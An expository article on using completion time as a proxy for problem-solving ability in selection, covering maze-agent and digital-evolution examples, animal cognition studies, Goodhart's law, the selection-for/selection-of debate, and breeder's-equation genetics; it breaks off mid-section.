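# Proxy measures in evolutionary selection: completion time as a stand-in for problem-solving ability

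## Selection, fitness functions and proxies

Proxy selection means breeding for one trait by measuring another. A breeder or programmer who wants a skill that is hard to measure selects parents by a more easily measured quantity that tends to rise with it, hoping that the skill will improve too. A common choice is completion time, which is the time or number of steps from the start of a task until it counts as finished. Good problem-solvers tend to finish early, so if only the quick reproduce, the population should get better at solving problems. Sometimes it does, but sometimes the times fall while the skill stays the same. The same procedure underlies work in several fields. Psychologists have bred rats on their maze scores, biologists have watched self-copying programs compete inside a computer, and in 2025 and 2026 programmers used language models (AI systems that write text and code)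 to evolve programs for speed.

### The selection loop

In a simple example, a hundred simulated agents, each a small program, steer through a maze. Every agent has a genome, here a list of numbers that determines how it responds to walls and openings. The numbers are random at first. The experimenter starts each agent at the entrance, counts its steps to the exit, and keeps the twenty fastest. A copying routine then makes five copies of each, changing a few numbers at random in every copy, and the new hundred go through the maze again.

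In *Avida*, a chapter on a software platform for evolving programs, Ofria and Wilke reduce the many variants of this method to one recipe: create random candidate solutions, assign each a fitness value, select a subset mainly by that value, vary the selected candidates, and repeat from the evaluation step until one is good enough. The fitness function is the rule that turns a candidate's behaviour into that value. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) explain in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection of first-hand accounts from the field, that it is supposed to express what the researcher wants. In the maze, the fitness function is the step count, with lower counts ranked above higher ones.

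Selection acts only on completion time, measured here in steps. Suppose one agent in a maze compares the openings at each junction, remembers dead ends and finishes in 60 steps. Another finishes in 45 by turning left at every junction, which works because this maze's exit lies to the left. A third wanders at random and happens to finish in 40. If the cut for the top twenty falls at 50 steps, the careful agent leaves no copies and the other two leave five each. The wanderer's copies will mostly do badly because they do not inherit its luck. The habit of turning left is inherited, however, and may spread through the whole population within a few generations.

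The intended skill is the ability the experimenter wants to increase, here finding a way through unfamiliar mazes. The proxy is the quantity measured in its place, here the step count. A shortcut is a heritable trait, such as turning left, that improves the proxy without improving the intended skill.

### Artificial and open-ended selection

The maze loop is artificial selection, in which a person decides what counts as better, as a horse breeder does by mating the fastest horses. Digital evolution is the replication, mutation and selection of programs or simulated bodies in a computer. It can also run without an explicit fitness function. In this open-ended form, as Lehman and colleagues describe it, digital organisms compete for limited resources such as processor cycles and storage space, and those that reproduce persist.

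The biologist Thomas Ray ran the first successful experiment of this kind in the early 1990s with a system called Tierra. In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, Ray treats processor time as Tierra's energy and memory as its material. He began with one program, 80 instructions long, that only copied itself. Tierra gives each program a small slice of processor time in turn. Once memory is about 80 percent full, a routine called the reaper starts deleting programs, and it tends to delete old and error-prone ones first. No one scores the programs, but one that needs fewer instructions to copy itself leaves more copies before it is deleted. In *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*, Fortuna, Zaman and colleagues (2013) identify rapid self-replication as the only selective pressure in the system.

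Ray considered the absence of a fitness function a great advantage. He argued that selection by criteria built into a simulator could never be as creative as natural selection, because the organisms are not free to invent their own fitness functions. Even without a fitness function, however, Ray partly determined which programs would win by choosing how to share out processor time. He could make each program's slice proportional to its genome size raised to a power. With a power of one, size makes no difference; a higher power favours large programs and a lower one favours small programs.

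Avida, which Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown began in 1993, stands somewhere between the two. Its organisms also copy themselves, but the experimenter can reward them with extra processor cycles for carrying out computations such as adding two numbers. Ofria and Wilke define two quantities that together govern success. Merit sets how fast an organism's virtual processor runs relative to the others, and gestation time is the number of instructions the organism executes to produce one offspring. It follows that

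offspring per unit of time ∝ merit ÷ gestation time.

If an organism with a gestation time of 200 instructions acquires a computation that takes 50 more, its gestation time rises by a quarter. The mutation is therefore advantageous only if the reward raises the organism's merit by more than a quarter. The experimenter uses the reward to bring an intended skill back into a system that otherwise favours only fast copying. Shortcuts also become possible again, because an organism may find some other way to copy faster.

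### Why experimenters select on something else

Selecting directly on a skill is rarely possible. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) give three reasons in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, a survey of failing proxies across biology, economics and neuroscience. Many goals are not directly observable. Nobody can foresee every situation in which a measure will stop tracking its goal. And choosing consistently among candidates requires ranking them, which in practice means using a single scale. To pick the best twenty of a hundred agents, for example, an experimenter needs one number per agent, even if that number cannot fully describe how the agent navigates.

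Another reason to use a proxy is that fairer tests take more time and computation. A fairer test of navigation might run every agent through fifty unfamiliar mazes. For a hundred agents over a thousand generations, that takes five million runs, compared with a hundred thousand in a single maze. Testing live animals takes far longer, since every test requires a keeper's time and every generation takes months.

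Some skills give no signal until they are complete. If no agent in the first generation reaches the exit, a test that records only success or failure gives every agent the same score, so selection cannot favor any of them. Experimenters therefore look for a measure that registers partial progress. Lehman and colleagues give the example of scoring a legged robot by how far it walks before it falls, which ranks a robot that takes two steps above one that takes none. Completion time helps little at this stage because an agent that never finishes has no completion time. The experimenter has to assign it one, usually the time limit, or add a second measure such as distance from the exit.

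Proxies of this kind can also arise through natural selection, without an experimenter. John and colleagues give an example from ecology in which marsupial mothers use the time a newborn takes to find a teat as a proxy for the offspring's quality.

### Which time, and is speed the goal?

Writers on this subject use "time" for at least six quantities. In some cases the experimenter wants speed itself, and in others speed is only a proxy for an ability.

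| Quantity | What it counts | Is speed the goal? |
|---|---|---|
| A rat's seconds in a maze | Seconds from release until the rat reaches the end | No. Speed stands in for the ability to learn or find the route |
| Simulated steps | Ticks of the simulation's own clock | Usually not. Few steps stand in for good navigation or planning |
| Learning trials used | Attempts an individual needs before it performs to a set standard | Only if the intended skill is fast learning of that task; otherwise it stands in for a broader ability |
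| Processor time | Time a processor spends executing a program | Yes, if the program still gives correct results |
| Wall-clock time | Time that passes in the outside world between start and finish | Yes, on the same condition, since users have to wait that long |
| Time to replicate | Instructions or time an organism needs to produce one offspring | In open-ended evolution it is part of fitness itself; where the experimenter rewards tasks, it is only the means of payment |

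Simulated time does not depend on the speed of the computer. Neither does the number of instructions executed, which Ray used to measure time. His original program needed 839 instructions for its first replication and 813 for each later one. The later replications took fewer because the program measures its own length only once, during the first replication, and not because it had improved.

A program's running time can be measured as processor time or wall-clock time, and the two can differ widely. A sleeping program uses almost no processor time while wall-clock time keeps passing. Lehman and colleagues report a project in which evolved programs avoided a limit on processor use by sleeping forever.

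When an engineer evolves a sorting program to be faster, running time directly measures what the engineer wants. But the engineer wants speed only if the program sorts correctly, and usually judges correctness by a finite set of tests, which are then a proxy for it.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The economist Charles Goodhart gave the best-known warning about such measures in a 1975 article on monetary policy. He observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it for control, a remark that *Embedded Agency* (2019) reproduces. Most people know Goodhart's law in a later wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Campbell's law, named after the psychologist Donald Campbell, is that the more a society relies on a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more it corrupts the indicator and distorts the process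 the indicator was meant to monitor.

Both men had in mind people, who notice incentives and respond to them. John and colleagues argue that intention is unnecessary, so the laws could also apply to maze agents, which have no motives. On their account, pressure on a proxy arises whenever individuals gain or lose by it and the system is complex enough to contain causes of a good score that do not depend on the goal. Random mutation will sooner or later produce some of those causes, and selection will keep them. They also note that this pressure does not necessarily make the proxy fail. A proxy can remain informative if the goal is causally tied to it, as biologists assume for animal signals that no individual can fake. An experimenter who draws a new maze for every trial has at least removed the reward for always turning left.

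The damage from selecting on a proxy depends partly on how the proxy and the goal are statistically related. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, two of which apply directly to the maze. In the regressional kind, the proxy correlates imperfectly with the goal, so selecting on the proxy also selects for noise. An agent that wanders to the exit by luck and places in the top twenty is an example. In the extremal kind, selection pushes the population into a range where the old correlation no longer exists. A short step count may well indicate better navigation among random starting agents, but this may not hold fifty generations later, when step counts are shorter than any in the first population. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between the two kinds to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and describes the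 extremal kind as harder to anticipate.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) puts the question in a very simple model:

M = G + ξ

Here M is the measure, G the true goal and ξ the discrepancy between them. For the maze, M would be a speed score, G the contribution of navigation, and ξ everything else that makes an agent quick or slow. If the discrepancy follows a normal distribution, in which extreme values are very rare, the analysis yields only a very weak form of Goodhart's law. If it instead follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal, enormous discrepancies are more common than enormous skill. Measure and goal then correlate negatively among the top scores, and selecting harder does harm. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) adds that the outcome can depend heavily on how goal and discrepancy are related.

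The model describes choice from a fixed pool, whereas evolution keeps producing new variants from the winners, so the model's results do not carry over unchanged. They still suggest that a rare fault could matter more than gradual improvement. Better navigation might save an agent a few steps per generation, while a mutation that triggers a fault in the step counter might cut the recorded count to zero at once. Even if such mutations are very rare, a single one is enough for selection to favour it and spread it through the population.

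### Exploited measures and misread scores

When a population records excellent completion times but turns out to lack problem-solving ability, the fault may lie in the measurement or in the experimenter's conclusion. Lehman and colleagues discuss both possibilities together, observing that experimenters often overestimate how well a number reflects the success they have in mind, and that it is often easier for evolution to exploit a loophole than to produce the desired result. The two faults are worth separating because they need different fixes.

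Suppose a gap in the simulator's collision code lets agents pass through walls, and after thirty generations every agent does. The population has exploited the measure, and its step counts no longer reflect maze-solving at all. The experimenter has to fix the collision code and run the experiment again.

Suppose instead that the walls hold, every trial uses a new maze, and the average count falls from 90 steps to 70 because the agents have stopped standing still at junctions. They choose turnings no better than before. The counts are accurate and the agents do reach the exit sooner, but the experimenter would be wrong to write that they have become better at finding their way. The step count is enough if the aim is only a quick arrival, but if the aim is navigation, the experimenter needs a separate count of wrong turnings.

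Losing hesitation and walking through the wall are both shortcuts, and selection rewards them in the same way. Exploits like walking through the wall are often easier to notice because the scores can be absurd. If an agent crosses a maze in 12 steps when the shortest path is 40, the experimenter has reason to check the simulator. A fall from 90 steps to 70 looks like ordinary progress. To find out whether it reflects better problem-solving, the experimenter needs a held-out test, which measures the intended skill and plays no part in selection.

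## What a completion time measures

The fall from 90 steps to 70 came from agents that stopped hesitating, but hesitation is only one of the things that can lengthen a completion time. An animal facing a baited puzzle box has to notice it, walk over, start handling it, keep going through failed attempts and find the solution. How long that takes depends on its problem-solving ability, but also on how hungry and wary it is, how fast it moves, how long it persists, whether it has met a similar latch before, what it tries first, and luck.

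Suppose two animals, A and B, are equally good at working out a latch. Their times could still differ by a factor of two:

| Part of the time | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before approaching the box | 4 s | 22 s |
| Walking to the box and around it | 8 s | 14 s |
| Pauses to look round or groom | 3 s | 14 s |
| Attempts in the wrong place, a matter of luck | 10 s | 15 s |
| Working out and opening the latch | 15 s | 15 s |
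| Completion time | 40 s | 80 s |

Now add an animal C, which matches B in everything except that it needs only 10 seconds for the latch. C is the best solver of the three and finishes in 75 seconds. An experimenter who breeds from the fastest will keep A. (Real times do not add up so neatly, since a hungry animal may both approach sooner and try more things per second.)

Some researchers include the early parts on purpose. *Characterizing innovators*, a study of chickadees, timed each bird from the beginning of the trial because a wild bird also has to find and touch a new food source before it can exploit it. Birds that explored more were more likely to solve a lever-pulling task, but they did not touch the lever more often. The paper suggests that they may have solved it faster because they approached it sooner.

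### Construct validity

Psychologists have the same difficulty with intelligence and anxiety, which no instrument measures directly. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, proposed judging a test of such an attribute by checking predictions from a theory of the attribute. These predictions cover what the scores should correlate with, what they should be unrelated to, and what should change them. Confidence that the test measures the attribute grows as the predictions come true. If one fails, the test or the theory may be wrong.

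Engelhardt and Goldhammer (2019) applied this reasoning to time data in *Validating test score interpretations using time information*. They predicted from theory that the relation between speed and ability in reading would depend on how well a person retrieves word meanings, and that the relation in number-series reasoning would depend on perceptual speed. Each relation depended on the predicted skill and not on the other.

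If a puzzle-box time reflects problem-solving ability, individuals that do well on one puzzle should do well on a different one. If the ability involves learning, they should also get quicker with practice and keep using a method that worked. A change in hunger should have little effect on how they rank.

### Solving times in animals

Several of these predictions failed for the pheasant chicks in *A problem with problem solving* (van Horik and Madden, 2016). The researchers raised 200 chicks under the same conditions so that age and past experience could not explain the differences between them. Each chick entered a test chamber alone and voluntarily. One mealworm lay in the open, 4 cm from the apparatus, and another was inside the apparatus behind clear plastic. The time a chick took to reach the exposed worm measured its readiness to approach, and the number of times it pecked the apparatus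 measured its persistence.

In one task the chick had to knock the lid off an upturned shot glass, and in another it had to tip the whole glass over. A randomly chosen half of the birds later received a petri dish with a lid that came off if they pulled a wire loop or levered a matchstick. The chicks got each task twice, on consecutive days. A trial ended when the chick got the inner worm or after 120 seconds.

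On the first attempt at each task, between 43 and 50 percent of the birds that took part got the inner worm. Birds that reached the free worm quickly were more likely to succeed. Solvers also pecked more, even though success ended their trials early. Success with one shot glass predicted success with the other, but neither predicted success with the petri dish. Practice did not clearly help. Among birds that solved a task on both days, the average time went from 36 to 42 seconds with the lid, 36 to 35 with the tipping glass, and 37 to 24 with the dish, but none of these changes was statistically significant. Of the 20 birds that opened the dish twice, 11 used the same method again and nine switched.

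Van Horik and Madden conclude that differences in motivation alone may account for who succeeded. However, two trials per task are weak evidence that the birds did not learn. The improvement with the petri dish was large but came from only 20 birds and narrowly missed significance (P = 0.08), and they think more practice might have made it clear. Among birds that succeeded twice, and among those that failed twice, a chick's approach time on one day barely predicted its time on the next. A breeder who kept the quickest chicks from a single trial would therefore partly be choosing chicks that happened to be quick that day.

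Eagerness for food did not always help birds remove the lid either. When the petri dish was empty, 12 of the 17 birds that took the free worm also removed the lid, compared with 38 of 83 when there was a worm inside. Birds that could see the worm pecked at the clear plastic above it, which does not help remove the lid.

In *Measuring variation in cognition*, Rowe and Healy (2014) warned that researchers who were vague about which ability they were testing would struggle to design suitable experiments and might misread their data. Thornton, Isden and Madden (2014) replied in *Toward wild psychometrics* that the approach under criticism could not establish that individual differences were cognitive at all, and recommended tests grounded in psychology. But in *Do detour tasks provide accurate assays of inhibitory control?*, van Horik, Langley and colleagues (2018) suspect that non-cognitive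 traits also affect one standard test of this kind, in which an animal must reach around a transparent barrier. Troisi et al. (2021) cite many studies that found little evidence that an animal's score for an ability carries over from one context to another.

Later work supports motivation as one influence on problem-solving performance, but not the only one. *Motivation, accuracy and positive feedback through experience explain innovative problem solving* reports an experiment on great tits from lines bred for fast or slow exploration. Food-deprived birds touched the device sooner, were more likely to solve it and found more of its three solutions. *Grow up, be persistent, and stay focused* found that 60 percent of the free-ranging possums that failed their first trial were watching for danger in the last second of that trial. These possums may have been able to solve the problem but were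 attending to possible threats instead.

In *Links Between Cognition and Fitness*, Doligez and Cauchard (2022) collect several studies of whether wild animals that solve problems also breed more successfully. If great tits that solve a puzzle at the nest also raise more young, the reason may be ability, or it may be that parents with many chicks try harder to get in. *How to solve novel problems*, a study in which wild great tits had to solve a problem to reach their nestlings, draws on an earlier experiment by the same group in which brood size had no effect on solving, which is evidence against the explanation based on effort.

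The same study measured motivation by time spent at the nest box. This time did not determine success, and solvers spent less time there than non-solvers. These results are weaker evidence against an effect of motivation than they appear, because timing stopped when a solver got in but continued to the end of the test for non-solvers. Solvers would therefore tend to have shorter times whatever their motivation.

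Quickness is not always an advantage in nature, even when it reflects learning. Madden, Langley and colleagues (2018) report in *The quick are the dead* that pheasants that were slow to reverse a learned association survived longer after release.

### When slower people do better

In people, taking longer on a task can go with either more or less success. Goldhammer, Naumann and colleagues (2014) examined this relation in *The time on task effect in reading and problem solving*, using data from 1,020 adults in the German trial run of an international skills survey. The participants worked on a computer without an overall time limit. A typical reading task was to find the latest arrival time in a list of preschool rules. One problem-solving task was to go through a set of job sites and bookmark those that required neither a fee nor registration.

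The analysis predicts the chance of a correct answer from four things:

log-odds of a correct answer = constant + person's skill + easiness of the task + β × log(time)

The coefficient β is the effect of time. If it is positive, slower answers are more often correct; if it is negative, faster ones are. Goldhammer and colleagues let β vary between tasks and between people, with these results:

| | Able person, easy task | Average effect | Less able person, hard task |
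|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | −1.90 | −0.69 | +0.55 |
| Problem solving | −0.62 | +0.56 | +1.69 |

Their explanation is that practice makes some mental operations automatic. A good reader understands a simple notice without effort, so taking a long time over it is a sign of difficulty. An unfamiliar problem requires planning and checking, which take time, and weaker solvers can partly compensate by taking longer. The study does not prove that taking longer caused the better answers, because participants set their own pace and the more motivated ones may have both worked longer and thought harder.

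Across 182 people, total time on the job-site task had no significant relation to success, but Goldhammer and colleagues found opposing relations when they used the computer's log to divide that time by page. More time on the two pages that met the criteria was associated with success (+0.96), while more time on the list of search results, which gave no clue to the answer, was associated with failure (−1.78). Time on the three irrelevant pages made no significant difference. Selecting the fastest people would have favoured both those who spent little time on the list and those who spent little on the pages that met the criteria.

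### The speed-accuracy trade-off

A person who hurries through a task makes more mistakes. This speed-accuracy trade-off holds within each individual, but Goldhammer and colleagues point out that the faster of two people can also be the more accurate. Suppose Ann solves 80 percent of problems at 20 seconds each and 95 percent at 40 seconds, while Ben solves 60 percent at 40 seconds and 75 percent at 80. Both are more accurate when they slow down, but if both choose their slower pace, Ann is both faster and more accurate than Ben.

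A short time can therefore mean greater ability or just more haste. If a wrong answer counts as finished, selection on time alone rewards guessing. Many tasks, such as mazes and puzzle boxes, end only with success, so that errors cost time. If each attempt takes t seconds and succeeds with probability p, independently of the attempts before it, and each error costs a further c seconds, then

expected completion time = (t + (1 − p) × c) ÷ p

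With no extra time penalty for errors, Ann takes 25 seconds on average if she rushes and 42 if she is careful. If each error adds 100 seconds, she averages 50 seconds when rushing and about 47 when careful. Her ability is the same in both cases, but a population selected for short times would evolve towards haste without the penalty and towards care with it. Van Horik and Madden suggest penalising errors in animal tests, so that an animal can get a problem wrong as well as fail to complete it.

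### Unfinished trials and deadlines

Many individuals never finish. Van Horik and Madden list earlier studies in which the success rate was 15 percent among 62 hyenas, 10 percent among 135 meerkats and 14 percent among 236 great tits and blue tits.

The rule for scoring unfinished trials can reverse a ranking. Suppose agent P solves three trials out of ten, in 30 seconds each, and does not finish the other seven. Agent Q solves nine but takes 60 seconds for each.

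| Scoring rule | P | Q | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over finished trials only | 30 s | 60 s | P |
| Unfinished trials count as the 120 s limit | 93 s | 66 s | Q |
| The limit is 40 s, and unfinished trials count as 40 s | 37 s | 40 s | P |
| Share solved within 120 s | 30% | 90% | Q |
| Share solved within 40 s | 30% | 0% | P |

Dropping the unfinished trials is the worst of these rules, because failing then doesn't hurt an agent's score. Recording the time limit as the completion time penalizes failure, but it gives the same time to an agent that was one second from finishing and one that would never have finished.

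Statisticians call such a time censored. A bird still pecking at 120 seconds needs more than 120 seconds to solve the problem, if it can solve it at all. Survival analysis, a set of methods for studies in which some patients are still alive at the end, uses that information. At each moment, it calculates what share of the individuals still working finish. This gives a fair comparison between groups when a fixed limit ends the trials. It is less reliable when animals choose to leave, as a nervous possum might, because those that leave may differ from those that stay. It also doesn't help much in choosing parents, since two individuals that both ran out of time in a single trial still tie.

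The reason a trial failed is also worth recording. The free worm made it possible to tell pheasant chicks that never took part from those that tried and failed.

A deadline converts a completion time into a pass or a fail. With a limit of 60 seconds, animal A from the first example passes at 40 seconds and B fails at 80, although they are equally good with latches. With a limit of ten minutes, both pass, and their difference in temperament no longer affects the result. A generous deadline is therefore a simple way to stop rewarding hurry, though the test takes longer to run and still favours animals that persist. Van Horik and Madden acknowledge that they might have seen more successes with a limit above 120 seconds.

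A fixed deadline also stops distinguishing between agents once they all meet it, whereas a rule that keeps the fastest twenty of a hundred continues to favour faster agents. A tight deadline can favour an agent whose times vary widely over one that is faster on average. With a 60-second limit, an agent that always takes 70 seconds never passes, while one that takes either 30 or 130 seconds with equal chance passes half the time, although it averages 80 seconds.

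### Selection for and selection of

When several traits shorten a completion time and others merely accompany them, saying what selection has favoured takes some care. The philosopher Elliott Sober drew the distinction that most writers use, and illustrated it with his son's toy in a 1984 essay, *Force and Disposition in Evolutionary Theory*. The toy is a closed cylinder containing a stack of discs, with large holes in the top disc and smaller holes in each one below. Balls of several sizes start at the top, and balls of the same size have the same colour. After a good shake, the smallest balls, which are all black, are at the bottom. There was selection *of* black balls, since they got through, but selection *for* smallness only, since their size let them through.

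Sober (2010) argues in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws* that there is selection for a trait in a population if and only if having the trait causes organisms in that population to reproduce more successfully. His example is the heart, which pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Every animal with one of these traits has the other, so both spread together, but presumably only the pumping helped animals reproduce.

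Luque (2016), in *From Toys to Games*, objects that the toy makes selection look like a filter. On an island with plenty of food, every bird may survive and breed, but birds with a faster metabolism can still take over by leaving more young. The distinction between selection *for* and selection *of* still holds, because it concerns causes and does not require that anything be eliminated.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini attacked the distinction in *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010). As Sober reconstructs their argument, a claim that selection favoured pumping and not thumping implies a counterfactual: if the two traits had occurred separately, pumping would have spread and thumping would not. Selection could be sensitive to this difference only if it had intentions, as a breeder does, or if there were laws about which traits it favours. Selection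 has no mind, and they hold that there are no such laws, because whether a trait helps depends so heavily on the circumstances. If so, when two traits always occur together, there is never selection for one without selection for the other.

They also applied the argument to the toy. Someone sifting flour wants what falls through, while someone panning for gold wants what stays behind, so they think that what a device sorts *for* depends on its user's purpose. Sober replies that in either case the device sorts by size and not by colour.

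Sober's main reply is that selection for a trait is a causal relation, and a mindless process can have causes. An experimenter could muffle the hearts of some animals and stop the hearts of others from pumping, then see which change reduces survival. If two genes always occur together, a geneticist can disable each in turn. The counterfactual can be true even if the traits have never occurred separately in nature. Sober also disputes the claim about laws, citing a model by the statistician and biologist R. A. Fisher. The model implies that, under stated conditions, a surplus of males creates selection for producing daughters.

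In a reply to critics written for the paperback, Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini say they never doubted that there is a fact about which trait causes success, or that science can discover it. They object that the theory of natural selection cannot distinguish that trait from others that accompany it. Accepting that there is such a fact concedes most of what Sober needs, because he defines selection for a trait as that trait causing reproductive success.

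They add that it is easier to tell what artificial selection favoured, since one can ask the breeder. But the breeder's answer is a poor guide when the breeder uses a proxy. A psychologist who breeds the rats with the best maze scores may sincerely answer "intelligence", but that is the skill the psychologist meant to select. What selection favoured depends on what made some rats score better than others.

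In the counterfactual test, applied to the invented animals from the start of the section, the breeder keeps every animal that finishes within 65 seconds. B takes 80 seconds, so it leaves no offspring. If B had A's readiness to approach the box, with nothing else changed, its time would fall by 18 seconds to 62 and it would breed. If it had C's skill with latches instead, it would save 5 seconds and still fail. Both traits shorten the time, so selection favors both in such a population, but it favors readiness much more. How much skill with latches improves over the generations depends partly on whether offspring tend to inherit it along with readiness, which breeders measure as a genetic correlation.

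## How much skill is gained by selecting on a correlate

Speed here means a score that rises as completion time falls. If speed and skill have a positive genetic correlation, individuals with genes for finishing early also tend to have genes for solving well, so breeding from the fastest should raise skill somewhat. The gain depends on the strength of that correlation, how strictly the breeder selects, and how much of the variation in each trait offspring inherit. Geneticists worked out the formulas for livestock and crops, but the formulas also apply to programs that reproduce with mutations.

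### The breeder's equation

Suppose a breeder tests a large group of rats that average 50 points for speed, and mates only the fast ones, which average 60. The difference of 10 points is the selection differential, S. The pups will probably average less than 60, because some of their parents were fast for reasons they cannot pass on, such as hunger or a lucky first turn. The breeder's equation predicts

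R = h² × S

where R, the response, is the change in the average from one generation to the next, and h² is the heritability of the trait. With a heritability of 0.5, the pups should average 55.

S depends on the units of the score, so *Selection Response*, a textbook chapter from Iowa State University, divides it by the trait's standard deviation in the population to get the selection intensity, i. If the scores are normally distributed, keeping the best fifth of a large population gives an intensity of about 1.4, and keeping the best twentieth gives about 2.06.

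### Robertson's identity

The breeder's equation predicts the trait on which the breeder selects. Predicting a skill that the breeder never measures takes a more general rule, which the geneticist Alan Robertson derived for animal breeding:

change in a trait's average = cov(A, w)

An individual's breeding value, A, is the total additive effect of its genes on the trait. Its relative fitness, w, is its number of offspring divided by the population average. The covariance of A and w is positive if individuals with high breeding values tend to leave more offspring.

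In a hypothetical population, five agents have breeding values for navigation (A) of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, an average of 6. Only the agent with 8 reproduces, and it leaves five exact copies, so its relative fitness (w) is 5 and that of the others is 0. The new average is 8, a gain of 2. The covariance of A and w is also 2, because the average of A × w is 40 ÷ 5 = 8 and the product of their averages is 6 × 1 = 6. The gain would be the same whether the experimenter chose that agent for its navigation, its speed or its colour.

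*Dynamical BLUP modeling of reaction norm evolution* derives the breeder's equation from the identity in one step. If only an individual's measured score is known, the best estimate of its breeding value is h² times that score's distance from the average. The covariance of that estimate with fitness is h² × S.

A trait can be correlated with success and still not evolve. Hajduk, Walling and colleagues (2020), in *The 'algebra of evolution'*, applied the identity to 26 breeding seasons of superb fairy-wrens in Canberra, covering 3,808 nestlings. Forty percent of the young birds died in the four weeks after leaving the nest, and heavier nestlings were more likely to survive. Weight and survival were both partly heritable, but birds with genes for greater weight showed no sign of surviving better, so there was no evidence that this selection would make the population heavier. The standardised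 effect of measured weight on survival was 0.108, while the effect of breeding value for weight was −0.025, with an interval from −0.19 to 0.107, which is wide enough to allow a weak genetic link. Good and bad periods seem to have affected both weight and survival.

If healthier litters of rats run faster and learn better, speed and skill will correlate across the colony, but a breeder who keeps the fastest rats may simply be choosing those that had a good start in life.

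### The correlated response

Let X be speed and Y the skill. Walsh (2023), in *Selection on Multiple Traits*, derives the gain in Y from the gain in X. Selection on speed raises the average breeding value for speed by i × h_X × σ_A(X), where σ_A(X) is the standard deviation of those breeding values. For each unit of that gain, the breeding value for skill rises by r_A × σ_A(Y) ÷ σ_A(X). Multiplying the two cancels σ_A(X). Since σ_A(Y) equals h_Y × σ_Y, the correlated response is

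CR = i · h_X · h_Y · r_A · σ_Y

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| i | Intensity of selection on speed | 1.4 |
| h_X | Square root of the heritability of speed | √0.5 ≈ 0.71 |
| h_Y | Square root of the heritability of the skill | √0.3 ≈ 0.55 |
| r_A | Genetic correlation between speed and skill | 0.6 |
| σ_Y | Phenotypic standard deviation of the skill, that is, its spread among individuals as measured | 1 |

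In this example, skill increases by about 0.33 standard deviations per generation. Selecting directly on skill at the same intensity would increase it by i × h_Y² = 1.4 × 0.3 = 0.42, so selecting on the proxy achieves about 77 percent of the gain from direct selection.

Walsh warns that the parents' advantage in a trait the breeder did not select on does not by itself predict the offspring's gain in that trait. Suppose the selected parents exceed the average by 10 points in the first trait and, because the two traits correlate, by 5 points in the second. Multiplying those 5 points by a heritability of 0.3 for the second trait gives a gain of 1.5 points, but the offspring could gain, lose or stay the same, depending on the genetic correlation between the traits.

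When several traits are correlated, one can increase even though selection is acting against it. In Walsh's example, the parents of the next generation have 10 units less oil than average, 10 more protein and 100 more yield. Treating each trait separately predicts a gain of 2.7 in protein. A calculation that includes all the correlations predicts a gain of 12.3 and also shows that selection was acting against protein. Protein rose only because of its correlations with the other two traits.

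A proxy can do better than direct selection. At equal intensity it does so when

r_A · h_X > h_Y

In the worked example, the left side is 0.42 and the right side is 0.55, so direct selection produces the larger gain. But a direct test of a skill may be so unreliable that its scores have a heritability of only 0.1. Direct selection would then raise the skill by 0.14 standard deviations per generation, and selection on speed would raise it by 0.19.

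A measure that is easier to take also allows stricter selection. The general condition in *Selection on Multiple Traits* multiplies each side by its own selection intensity. Suppose an experimenter needs twenty parents and can either test the skill of 100 agents or time 400. Keeping twenty of the 400 raises the intensity to 2.06 and the gain in skill to 0.48, compared with 0.42 from direct selection.

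### How a shortcut takes over

The correlated response treats speed as a single trait, but the last section showed that many traits affect a completion time. Let the score be the sum of three independent parts:

score = skill + shortcut + noise

Offspring fully inherit the skill and the shortcut but none of the noise. By Robertson's identity, the gain in either heritable part is approximately

gain = i × (covariance of that part with the score) ÷ (standard deviation of the score)

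At first, the skill and the noise each have a variance of 1, and no agent has the shortcut. The score's standard deviation is √2, so at an intensity of 1.4 the skill gains 0.99 points per generation. Later, mutations produce agents that use the shortcut to different degrees, and its variance reaches 4, which raises the score's standard deviation to √6. The skill now gains 1.4 × 1 ÷ √6 = 0.57 points per generation, while the shortcut gains 1.4 × 4 ÷ √6 = 2.29.

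| | Gain in skill | Gain in shortcut | Gain in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shortcut | 0.99 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Independent shortcut, variance 4 | 0.57 | 2.29 | 2.86 |
| Shortcut at the skill's expense | −0.40 | 2.02 | 1.62 |

The experimenter sees only the last column. When the independent shortcut appears, the score improves almost three times as fast, but progress in the skill drops by two-fifths. The skill improves more slowly because it now accounts for a smaller part of the difference between winners and losers, even though it is no less useful than before.

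In the last row, the skill declines. Agents might have limited memory, so that those with more instructions for rushing have fewer for recording dead ends. If the skill and the shortcut have a covariance of −1.5 (a correlation of −0.75), the skill's covariance with the score is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and the score's standard deviation is √3. Better navigation still shortens the time, other things being equal, but good navigators tend to be slow because they lack the shortcut. The skill declines whenever its negative covariance with the shortcut is larger than its own variance, which can happen only if the shortcut varies more than the skill.

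### Why a correlation measured beforehand may not last

The correlation between skill and score was 0.71 before the shortcut appeared. It fell to 0.41 once the independent shortcut had a variance of 4, and to −0.29 with the trade-off. An experimenter who measured the correlation in the first generation could not have detected the shortcut, because it did not exist yet.

A genetic correlation can also change without new mutations. If it arises because separate genes for the two traits happen to occur together, it decays as sexual reproduction reshuffles those genes. A correlation that arises because single genes affect both traits lasts longer, but it still changes as selection alters how common each gene is.

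Bohren, Hill and Robertson (1966), in *Some observations on asymmetrical correlated responses to selection*, used a computer to follow four genes over nine generations. The genes affected two traits, called speed and skill here. One gene affected only speed, one affected only skill, one raised both, and the last raised speed but lowered skill. In one case, all four genes had effects of equal size. The version of the last gene that favoured speed made up only a fifth of the copies, while both versions of the other genes were equally common.

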